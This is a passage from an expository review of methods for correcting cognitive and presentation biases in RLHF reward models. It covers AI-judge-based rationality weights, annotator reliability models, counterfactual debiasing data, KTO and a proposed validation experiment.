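In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues give every comparison its own rationality parameter. An AI judge reads the prompt, the two answers and the annotator's choice, then estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. A formula converts D into β:

β = σ(k(θ − D)).

Here σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the Bradley–Terry model. The threshold θ is the value of D at which β equals one half, and k sets how steeply β falls around it. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5:

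| D | β |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.95 |
| 0.4 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.27 |
| 0.8 | 0.05 |

D depends on the annotator's choice as well as the question. In a problem by Tversky and Kahneman, people read about Linda, an outspoken woman concerned with social justice, and most judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This can't be true, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. An annotator who makes this mistake gets a high D and a low β, while one who avoids it keeps a β near 1.

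Horter and colleagues use β to scale the utility gap, which is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected one's. The loss for one comparison is then −log σ(β × gap). A developer could instead use β to weight the loss, as −β × log σ(gap). Suppose annotators pick B over A 55% of the time and every comparison has β = 0.5. Weighting halves every term of the loss, so the best-fitting gap is still 0.2 in B's favour, as it would be without β. Scaling doubles the gap to 0.4, because β × gap must equal 0.2 to predict the 55% share.

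Neither version changes which answer is ahead unless β differs between the two choices. Suppose it does: the 45% of choices for A get D = 0.2, and the 55% for B, which headings have inflated, get D = 0.8. The best-fitting gaps are then:

| Loss | Fitted gap, A over B | Implied share for A |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −0.2 | 45% |
| Weighted loss | 2.8 | 94% |
| Scaled gap | 3.5 | 97% |
| Annotators' considered preference | 0.2 | 55% |

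Both versions correctly put A ahead, but they exaggerate its lead more than tenfold. People choosing on reflection would still pick B 45% of the time, and the low β removes nearly all of those choices along with the distorted ones.

### Results on CogBias and BRU

The main test used CogBias, a collection of multiple-choice questions designed to trigger cognitive biases in language models. Horter and colleagues used about 29,000 questions on 29 biases. For each question, they kept only the least biased option, which they treated as correct, and the most biased one. To simulate annotators, they included four copies of each training question, marking the biased option as preferred in three and the correct option in one.

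They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train a language model, Mistral-7B, which had to answer A or B. A related Mistral model served as the judge. With k = 30 and θ = 0.40, β fell more steeply than in the example above, from 0.82 at a D of 0.35 to 0.18 at a D of 0.45.

On 2,900 new questions, the language model picked the correct option 42.4% of the time before training and 67.6% afterwards. With β fixed at 1, it fell to about 1.8%, because it had learned what most of the labels said. Other fixed values and random ones did about as badly. The researchers also varied the proportion of biased labels:

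| Biased labels per correct label | Accuracy, β fixed at 1 | Accuracy, β set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

A second base model, Qwen3-8B, improved from 45.8% to 60.0% when there were three biased labels for every unbiased one. Training on CogBias did not significantly change Mistral's score on TruthfulQA, an unrelated test of factual answers.

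The smaller test used BRU, a set of 205 questions on eight biases, with 21 questions held out. The judge, ChatGPT 5.2, identified the more biased option in 98% of pairs. Even so, the trained model's accuracy was 49.2%, no better than guessing between the two options. Accuracy was 9–10% with fixed β and about 41% before training, but the gain over the untrained model was not statistically significant. The training set of about 160 questions may have been too small.

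On CogBias, success depended almost entirely on whether the judge could recognise the bias. For the 21 biases on which the judge's accuracy exceeded 85%, the trained model beat the fixed-β version by more than 80 percentage points. For the four on which its accuracy was below 55%, the gain was at most one point. Few gains fell in between because, under the loss function, the correct option receives the higher reward only if its share of the labels times its β is larger than the same product for the biased option. With three biased labels for every correct one, the correct option's β must be more than three times as large, so the judge's β values either reverse the majority preference or have almost no effect.

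### What the judge contributes

The most informative row is the one with equal numbers of labels, where each question has one label for each option. These labels cancel out, so a reward model with a fixed β can learn nothing from them. With the judge, the model's accuracy was 82.7%, close to the judge's own 82.2% on a separate set of questions. Everything the model learned about which option was correct must have come from the judge, and adding more simulated annotators made the result worse. A developer would probably have done at least as well by ignoring the annotators and training on the judge's verdicts, but Horter and colleagues did not include that comparison.

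The reference answers also helped the judge. Using 20 labelled examples per bias, the researchers found the biases on which the CogBias judge was consistently wrong and reversed its scores for those biases. They also chose k and θ to separate correct options from biased ones on a validation set. Developers can't do either when nobody knows which chatbot answer is better.

Horter and colleagues argue that the method tolerates an inaccurate judge. They added noise to the judge's scores until its accuracy fell from 83% to 57%, and found that β still helped the correct option more when the judge was right than it hurt when the judge was wrong. But they only recalculated β and did not retrain the models. With three biased labels for every unbiased one, a slight advantage in β would not change the ranking.

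None of this is a problem for the Linda question, which has a logically correct answer, so a judge that can identify it is useful. Headings are harder, because calling a choice for B biased would require a standard for how much presentation ought to count. The researchers acknowledge that letting an AI overrule people's choices risks paternalism. They reply that they intervene only where long-running experiments have shown people to be less rational, but a preference for headings doesn't clearly meet that condition.

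The simulated annotators also had no considered preferences of their own, so the test can't show whether the method recovers any.

### β for annotators, topics and difficult pairs

A β that depends only on the question failed in this setting. When Horter and colleagues gave both options of each BRU question the same bias score, accuracy was 9.4%, about the same as with a fixed β.

Such a β can still help when the same reward model also learns from better comparisons. Suppose half the comparisons come from annotators who had time to check facts and gave accuracy its considered weight of 0.8, and half from hurried annotators who gave it 0.67. A reward model that treats all the comparisons alike learns a weight of roughly 0.73, which puts B slightly ahead of A. If the hurried comparisons count a tenth as much, the weight rises to about 0.79 and A leads. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for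 Unreliable Feedback* (Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan, 2024) similarly adjusts the Bradley–Terry model according to how well an annotator's feedback is expected to match the annotator's true preferences. The resulting reward models valued factual accuracy more than models trained with existing methods did. The approach needs some undistorted comparisons and a way to recognise them.

Reliability may also depend on the person and the subject. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) point out in *The Expertise Problem* that a teacher can be expert in some parts of a task and not in others. They built a benchmark for algorithms that have to choose which teacher to ask.

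Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, estimate a β for each annotator together with the utilities. Their β runs from 1 for a good annotator through 0 for random clicking to −1 for someone who reliably picks the worse option. They fix the scale of the utilities by convention, because the choices can't determine it. On 250,249 judgments of which of two faces was older, estimating β raised the share of correctly ordered pairs from 79.0% to 79.2%. On a smaller set about the difficulty of reading passages, the share rose from 68.0% to 69.6%. The advantage was much larger when they added simulated spammers, up to 44% of all annotators.

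Fitting a separate β for each annotator can't reveal a distortion that everyone shares, and allowing β to be negative could make the distortion worse. If most annotators choose responses for their headings, the few who check facts will disagree with them whenever accuracy and layout conflict. The algorithm may then classify the fact-checkers as adversaries and reverse their choices. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) applies the same signed parameter to learned reward functions, and *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) models rationality as a learned function that can be negative.

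FactorBT, a 2019 model that Shejole and colleagues tested, comes closer to correcting for context. It assumes that an annotator sometimes compares the two items and sometimes responds to irrelevant features of the task, such as an item's position on the screen. The analyst estimates both influences and keeps only the utilities. FactorBT scored 79.2% on faces and 69.5% on passages, about as well as the model with a β for each annotator. Like the "shown first" term described earlier, it requires a record of the irrelevant features.

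Other researchers estimate the probability that a label is the opposite of what the annotator meant. Xu, Ye and colleagues let this probability vary between comparisons in a version of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2025) infers the probability that each label is correct while estimating each annotator's reliability. Huang, Zong and colleagues, in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, treat unanimous pairs differently from those on which annotators disagree.

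Unlike down-weighting, a flipping model can in principle recover the right share. If headings turn 18% of the choices for A into choices for B, A's share falls from 55% to 45%. An analyst can reverse the calculation if they know the 18% rate, but they can't work out that rate from the choices alone.

### Tracing surface biases to the training data

A developer can also keep the existing labels and add comparisons that teach the reward model to ignore a feature. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried this for five features: length, list structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user).

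The first test measured how often reward models chose answers with more of each feature. For 100 questions per feature, GPT-4o rewrote an answer to strengthen the feature, then rewrote the result to weaken it again. The test compared these two rewritten versions so that traces of rewriting would appear in both. Three people judged each pair. The four reward models, all trained on a public collection called Skywork, chose the longer version 60% of the time, compared with 34% for people. They chose the version with more jargon 48% of the time, compared with 21% for people. Averaged over the five features, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs.

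To look for the source, the researchers examined 2,500 comparisons from Skywork. When only one of the two answers was a list, the list won 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it won 54.4% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

This suggests but doesn't prove that the models turned a slight imbalance in the data into a strong preference. In ordinary answers, jargon often comes with expertise, so annotators may have chosen the expertise, whereas rewriting an answer adds only the jargon. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that the difference may also arise because a feature is more salient to people when it is the main thing distinguishing two answers. If so, the human votes they used as a standard also contain a context effect.

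For the correction, they took Skywork pairs in which neither answer had the feature and asked GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer. The new comparison states that the original chosen answer is better than this altered one. They retrained the reward models on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, with some ordinary comparisons mixed in for structure and jargon. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals:

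| Feature | Preference for the version with more of it | Disagreement with the human majority |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

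Average disagreement fell to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon were clearly larger than chance would explain, and the three human judges for vagueness were the researchers themselves.

The results for structure and sycophancy point to a weakness of the method. Before retraining, the reward models already favoured lists about as much as people did, and sycophancy slightly less, so the retraining may have overcorrected. In every added pair, the worse answer has the feature, so the pairs include no case where it helps. How far the weight on the feature falls depends on how many pairs the developer adds, and nothing in the method stops it at the value people would endorse, which is 0.2 for answer B's headings.

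### Reweighting and causal methods

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, keep the Skywork comparisons but reweight them according to their measured effects. They begin with a trained reward model and sample many slightly different versions of its parameters. If a training pair's loss tends to rise and fall with the loss on a benchmark, giving that pair more weight should improve the benchmark score. They calculate how the two losses move together for every pair, solve for the weights that should produce the change they want, and train a new model with those weights.

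Their benchmark, RM-Bench, pairs correct answers with incorrect ones in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. In the easy comparisons the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and in the hard ones the incorrect answer does. The researchers aimed for worse results on the easy comparisons and better results on the hard ones:

| Comparisons | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
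| Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| Same style | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% |
| Overall | 66.9% | 66.4% |

The accuracy gap between easy and hard comparisons shrank from 45 points to 17, so the new model relied much less on style. Accuracy on pairs with the same style fell slightly, so the model was no better at recognising correct answers. A more detailed target, which separated subjects such as code and safety, raised accuracy on hard comparisons by 10.2 points and the overall score by 1.7, but lowered the score on another benchmark by 4.3. Because each weight belongs to a particular comparison, the researchers could trace an unwanted side effect on safety questions to a small class of training pairs.

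Other recent papers describe the problem in causal terms. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) distinguishes methods that weaken the influence of spurious attributes from those that strengthen the influence of relevant ones. RRM takes the first approach by adding training examples that break the link between an irrelevant feature and winning a comparison, and CROME takes the second by altering relevant attributes to create new examples. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates the reward model's internal representation into causal and non-causal factors, and aims for a reward that does not respond to non-causal factors such as length or style.

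*RewardExplainer* (2026) mixes its debiasing data in equal parts with general preference data and trains a comparison model on the same amount of general data alone. With this control, any difference between the models is less likely to come from extra training.

All these methods require someone to decide beforehand which features shouldn't matter. That decision is easy when one answer is correct and the other is wrong, as in RM-Bench. For answers A and B, treating presentation as non-causal would remove all the weight on presentation instead of only the excess, which is also the problem with adjusting chatbot rankings for style.

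### Building prospect theory into the loss

The health researchers treated loss aversion as a distortion and tried to remove it from people's answers. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) instead treat a value function like prospect theory's as a description of the value people get from an output. Their method, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), trains the language model to maximise that value.

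KTO needs only a label of "desirable" or "undesirable" for each output. Let r be the logarithm of how much more likely the model in training is to produce the output than the original model was, and let z₀ be a reference point based on the average of r. The value of an output is

v = λ_D × σ(β(r − z₀)) if it is desirable, and v = λ_U × σ(β(z₀ − r)) if it is undesirable.

Here β controls how quickly the value levels off, not how reliable an annotator is. The S-shaped σ replaces prospect theory's power function, which made training unstable. The two λ parameters replace loss aversion, but both equal 1 by default, so the standard version has no loss aversion. The researchers generally recommend giving gains 1 to 1.5 times as much weight as losses, because this worked best on benchmarks. They also leave out the probability weighting function because, they argue, people never see the full range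 of outputs a model could produce.

KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. Replacing DPO with KTO raised one model's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 40.0% to 53.5%. These results measure the quality of the trained models and don't show that the value function describes annotators.

KTO does help with noisy labels in one way, because an example has little influence once its value has levelled off. A "desirable" output to which the model gives a very low reward therefore barely affects training. At β(r − z₀) = −4, its influence is about 7% of the maximum. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, by contrast, a choice that strongly contradicts the current scores has close to the maximum influence. Mislabelled examples thus tend to have little effect on KTO training, but Ethayarajh and colleagues note that the same is true of correct examples that are hard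 to learn.

KTO does not protect against a distortion that annotators share. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that when labels for two outputs conflict, the default KTO update favours the output that the majority prefers. If B's headings raise its share of the choices to 55%, KTO favours B.

*Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) adds the distortion of probabilities that its predecessor lacked. It limits how far the probability of each word fragment can move during training, which Liu and colleagues argue mimics the way people misjudge probabilities. With this change, models trained on a fixed dataset performed as well as models trained on freshly generated answers. But most of the gain came from updating the reference model frequently, and the method also worked for mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong whatever people perceive. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they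 assume, without testing, that the distortion found with money gambles carries over to text.

### The missing test

No experiment described here randomised the context in which real annotators made their choices, trained reward models on those choices, and checked the scores against a separate measure of considered preference. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) is a partial precedent. It studied training with feedback from small language models and from people working under time limits. Time pressure is one kind of context, and a developer could assign it at random.

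A fuller test could use the design suggested earlier. Annotators would compare the same pairs of answers, but one randomly chosen group would first judge accurate, plain answers and the other polished, careless ones. The developer would then train several reward models from the same base model:

| Training labels | What the model would help to show |
|---|---|
| Each group's choices, uncorrected | How much the earlier answers change the scores |
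| Each group's choices, corrected | Whether the correction brings the two sets of scores together |
| Each group's choices, with the same values of β assigned at random | Whether any gain comes merely from giving some choices less influence |
| The AI judge's verdicts alone | Whether the annotators contribute anything |

Using one base model matters because reward models inherit tendencies from it. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten public reward models to score every possible one-token answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The scores distinguished more finely among positive words than among negative ones, and this reversed when the question was negative, much as framing affects people. Their analysis also suggests that some differences between reward models come from the underlying language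 model. Because the two uncorrected models in the proposed test share a base model, any difference between them beyond ordinary variation between training runs would have to come from the labels.

Agreement between the corrected models would not be enough, because a correction could move both to the same wrong score. The developer would also need to bring annotators back after some days, give them a fact-check of both answers and plenty of time, and show them any earlier choice that conflicts with their new one. Their final choice would count as their considered preference. The prompts for this session must not have been used in training or to set k, θ or any other parameter. The developer should again randomise what annotators see beforehand. If their considered choices still depended on what they had seen, there would be no single preference for the correction to recover.

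The scoring should compare predicted shares with considered shares. Counting only how often the model picks the right winner would give full credit to a correction that predicts 94% for A when the considered share is 55%. The experiment doesn't need to be very large. With 1,800 independent judgments per group, a five-point difference in the average share would be about three times its standard error, though more judgments would be needed if the same people made several each.
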